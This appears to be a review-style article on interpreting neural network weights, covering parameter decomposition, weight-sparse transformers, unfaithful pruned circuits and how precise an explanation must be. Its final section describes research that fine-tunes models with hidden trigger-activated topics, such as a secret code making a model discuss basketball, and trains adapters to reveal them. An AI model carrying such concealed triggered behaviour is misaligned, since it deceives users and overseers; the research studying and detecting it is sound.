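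Features in superposition have a similar problem. The network would do best if all their directions were at right angles, but it has too few dimensions for that. According to the argument, almost any random pattern of positive, negative and near-zero weights is about equally good, and the network settles on one early in training. Some features then overlap more than others by chance, and each weight shifts slightly to compensate for its own overlaps. More data or longer training can't remove these shifts, so the researcher calls this noise irreducible.

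The experiment is preliminary, and its unusual cut-off function and loss make the theory easier to apply. The theory also predicts that the values in each cluster follow a bell curve, but two clusters did not fit one well. With a more common cut-off function and loss, the clusters were messier.

If the explanation is right, the irregular part of a weight looks random but has a function. Training has adjusted each weight to that network's pattern of overlaps, so moving all the weights to the centres of their clusters would make the network worse. The researcher finds this somewhat encouraging for interpretability, because physicists can often describe the large-scale behaviour of such systems without tracking every small irregularity.

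## Splitting weights into readable parts, or training them to be sparse

Turner and colleagues suspected that they were calculating weights between the wrong units. Some researchers have tried to fix this problem by splitting a finished model's weights into new parts that are easier to read. Others train a model so that most of its weights are zero, which leaves fewer to read.

### Components that add up to the weights

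Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple patterns without considering what the network does with them. Parameter decomposition looks for patterns, called components, that each do one job. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need only a few of them. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the method uses the example of a model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact from the weights should not change the model's output on unrelated text.

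In the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), each component was a full set of the network's weights, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) confined each component to a single matrix and tested the components by switching off random selections of them. Researchers tried these methods mostly on toy networks whose workings they already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model.

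The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues left its embedding table whole and split the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. Each component has the form uvᵀ, like a pattern in the singular value decomposition. But components needn't be at right angles to one another, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

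VPD had room for 38,912 components and used about 10,000. Writing these down takes 15 to 38 million numbers, so the decomposition isn't necessarily shorter than the original matrices. Its advantage is that the model needs an average of only 205 components per token.

### Testing whether a component is needed

A separate network estimates the importance of every component at every token, from 0 to 1. A component with importance g may then have any strength m between g and 1:

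W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where g ≤ m ≤ 1 for each component

A component with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths.

This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant components together. Suppose one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, but switching off either one changes it by 3, so both count as important. The stricter rule also excludes components that have nothing to do with how the model works, such as a separate component for each training text that reproduces the right output for that text. Each would work alone, but they would interfere with one another once several were on.

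Nobody can try every combination. VPD tries random ones and also searches for the ones that change the predictions most, which is why its name includes "adversarial". Training the decomposition lowers a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in predictions under random strengths
- the change in predictions under the strengths found by the search
- the total importance of all components
- an extra penalty on components that are often important
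- the size of whatever the components leave out of the original matrices

The fourth term discourages merging unrelated jobs into one component. It multiplies a component's importance by a logarithm of its total importance over a batch of text. A component that is fully important for 2,000 tokens adds 2,000 × log₂ 2,001, or about 21,900, to the term, while two components that are each fully important for 1,000 tokens add about 19,900 in total.

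Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD uses more components simply because more are available. They varied the number available from half to four times that of the main run, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The transcoders they trained for comparison used more features whenever more were available.

### Running the model on a few components

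The table shows the loss on new text. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss, nats per token | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
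| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running on about 2% of the components in use therefore adds 0.23 nats. Removing the flat directions from OLMo-2 added 0.18 nats, but that edit was the same for every input, whereas VPD selects different components for each token.

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can evidently wreck the model's output. After 20 steps of the adversarial search for such combinations, the model's predictions had moved by 0.83 nats, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. After 160 steps, they had moved by 25 nats.

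VPD lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method was trained on its usual objective. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, although VPD still did better when the test objective differed from the training objective.

### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that still predicts "her". With an ordinary search, which switches off all other components, they found six that form two chains.

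The first chain starts at "princess". Two components in the first MLP module send information about the word to the last attention layer. One of them responds to female names and words about women, but also to some scientific text. Two attention components then carry the signal to the position of "lost", where they raise the score of "her". Removing the last of these components from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The second chain starts at "lost" and has two components, both in the third MLP module. One responds to verbs, and the other makes pronouns more likely.

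The explanation is easy to follow, and the same six components also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But a second search, which required the prediction to survive harmful combinations of the other components, found that 150 components were needed.

| What happens to the other components | Probability of "her" with 6 kept | With 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Random strengths | 96.9% | 99.9% |
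| Strengths chosen to do harm | below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six components predict the correct word, "her", more confidently than the full model does, which is a warning sign that they omit part of the calculation. The full model also contains components that make other words more likely and components that counteract those, and all of these were switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand the complete set of 150 components.

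They repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown". The larger set had 160 components, 95 of which also appeared in the same positions for the princess sentence. The smaller set again had six, but its gender components responded to both sexes, though more often to men. Running the princess sentence with only these six components produced "his", so the model may treat male pronouns as the default.

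Other components work in pairs inside an attention layer. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key component responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to the pronoun, mainly in one attention head but also in a second. The pair sometimes also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

If a component is labelled correctly, editing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues took a component that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction to the one for the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces. They compared the side effects with those of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better than the edit. Fine-tuning on 10 examples did less damage than the edit to nearby text but more to text in general. They acknowledge that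 they picked a favourable case, because the model has several components that respond almost only to emoticons.

Goodfire counts the decomposition as part of the "mounting evidence" that weights aren't impenetrably complex. The evidence is good for some individual components but weaker for whole calculations, because the maps of how components affect one another show only how strong each effect is for one particular input. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a map alone.

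### Training with most weights at zero

A model whose weights are nearly all zero has far fewer connections to read, and a unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a feature over many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

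They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and the nonzero weights between them, that achieved a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right answer). In this search, called pruning, they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation.

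The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP module, one hidden unit is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them have another function or none.

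Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. In tests, the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit's score, because the explanation correctly predicted a mistake in the unpruned model.

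Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on code. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best. A forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the inefficiency "terrible" but lists as an advantage the certainty that the connections contain no interference weights.

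Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the activations of the two, to learn about the ordinary models. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. A similar test on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

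Sparse weights may not make every kind of network easier to understand. In a study of vision models, sparse networks had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections than dense ones, but their units were no more selective and their features no easier to interpret.

### Small circuits that misstate the computation

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one in most cases, and the circuits looked readable. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't show what the models were actually doing.

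In the first test, Drori took sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" and changed the right answer from the pronoun to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Normal training would not teach a model this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

Pruning can create a behaviour by selectively deleting the parts of a model that counteract it. Suppose four parts add 3, 2, −2 and −3 to the score for the word "when". These cancel out, so the model has no tendency to write the word. Keeping only the first two parts gives the word a score of 5. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find many such combinations.

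The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. When the full model chose a pronoun, one attention head attended to the earlier name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to all words, and the answer was right only because the nodes that would have responded to the other words were missing. Some nodes also changed function. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

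Drori's clearest test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two names always belonged to people of opposite sex. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun that matches the first name, which is correct, or the opposite of the one that matches the second, a shortcut that fails when both names are of the same sex. The full model got 81% of sentences with same-sex names right, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 circuits met the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names were of the same sex.

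Drori had set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' method of fixing them at their averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Part of the problem may be that the model rescales its activations near the end. When little is left after pruning, rescaling amplifies it, so a weak push towards the right answer becomes a strong one. Keeping the original scale made circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

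Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. In the comments, one researcher welcomed the tests but was surprised by the results with zeros, having generally found smaller circuits with averages. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and recommended letting an adversary switch the discarded parts back on. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of text, or it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise. Drori had also cited earlier work in which similar searches did well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. A third commenter replied that finding a usable screw in a large heap of scrap metal wouldn't prove that the shape of a real screw reveals nothing about its purpose. That is fair, but someone who looks only at the result of the search can't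 tell whether the network learned that circuit or the search found it by chance.

Transcoders can have the same problem as pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that calculates its answer in several steps. A transcoder spanning several layers replaced those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right outputs but didn't match how the model computes them.

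### Reading one weight at a time

Sparse models can also be tested without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 small programs to recognise such places.

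To score a program, they put the weight back only where the program predicts it matters, then only in the other places. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If putting it back in the predicted places leaves an increase of 0.0002, those places account for 80% of the effect. If putting it back in the other places leaves an increase of 0.0009, they account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 75% and selects no more than half of the text.

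The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the programs and then reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between the columns shows how easily a description can fit by accident, especially in dense models. On new text, sparse models were clearly more readable, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. But even in the best model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed. The test is also modest, because a program can predict when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes. In one story model, for example, a weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

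### How exact must a reading be?

A set of six components and a set of 150 can both explain why the model writes "her", but at different levels of precision. In the forum post *Dmitry’s Koan*, Dmitry argues that we can interpret a neural network only at a chosen level of precision.

Dmitry describes two extremes in explaining a language model. One is a very crude model that predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous two or three in a large collection of text. Dmitry says these counts account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. But they predict text worse than GPT-1 and even much smaller transformers, and nobody would accept them as an explanation of Llama. The other extreme is a perfect explanation, which would have to cover every bit of error and noise that built up during training.

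VPD's results show that the share of the loss improvement preserved can be misleading. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.83 nats. Training lowered this by 8.12 nats, to 2.71. With only the selected components, the model has a loss of 2.94, which preserves 97% of the improvement. But the last few hundredths of a nat account for much of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. The original model had reached 2.94 after only 12% of its training, so whatever it learned in the other 88% may be missing from the explanation.

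Some imprecision is unavoidable. Training data contain errors and are only a sample of the world, and the result of training depends on random choices. A network can also only approximate many of the functions it learns. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 approximates its waves. Dmitry thinks an account of the idealised calculation is enough if it also shows that the weights approximate that calculation.

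Deciding which useful details an explanation may leave out is harder. A network can use spare weights to memorise single training examples, and explaining every one of them would be hopeless. Testing on new text rules out memorised details that help only on the training examples, but some memorised details also help on new text. For example, if fans have posted a line from an obscure story a few dozen times, it will probably turn up in both the training and the test text, so memorising it improves predictions on both. Dmitry thinks a good explanation should predict that the model stores such lines, but shouldn't have to describe each one.

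The post proposes using weaker versions of the same model as a scale. Researchers would choose a loss, find the point in training when the model had that loss, and check whether their finding already holds at that point. The share of training in the VPD table uses the same scale, but only to grade the decomposition as a whole.

Bushnaq and colleagues face the same choice with their adversarial search. With too little searching, explanations that leave out important parts are accepted, while with too much, good ones are rejected because the search can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits the input hardly uses. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the edits and inputs people care about. This is practical, but an explanation precise enough for changing emoticons may not be precise enough to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

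### Asking a model what fine-tuning changed

Sometimes it is enough to know what a change to the weights does, without knowing how. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter so that adding it to the weights of any of these versions would make that version describe its own change.

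In the first experiment, each version had a hidden topic. One Qwen3-8B version brought up basketball whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 with new topics. Without giving the code, they asked each one what topic it had been trained on. Another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale.

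The average grade was 4.76 with the adapter. Asking the same question without it scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a method that was given the secret code. It also scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a kind of trigger not used in its training.

In the second experiment, each version of the model had learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and had to name the headline. Using the adapter worked better than asking the model directly or having it write a story and summarising that. The story method did worse partly because the stories added details that weren't in the headline.

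The adapter changes the model so that it can report on itself, but the weights are no easier for a person to read. A researcher has to trust the report or check it another way. Goel and colleagues could check because they had made every change themselves. They also trained each adapter to answer only one question, so in the first experiment it gave the topic but not the trigger.

The adapters didn't generalize well to kinds of change they weren't trained on. An adapter trained on small LoRA updates also worked on larger ones. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, it still did well on Gemma3-4B but clearly worse on Qwen3-4B. An adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for news headlines, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues hope that training on many more kinds of change will help, but they haven't shown that it does.
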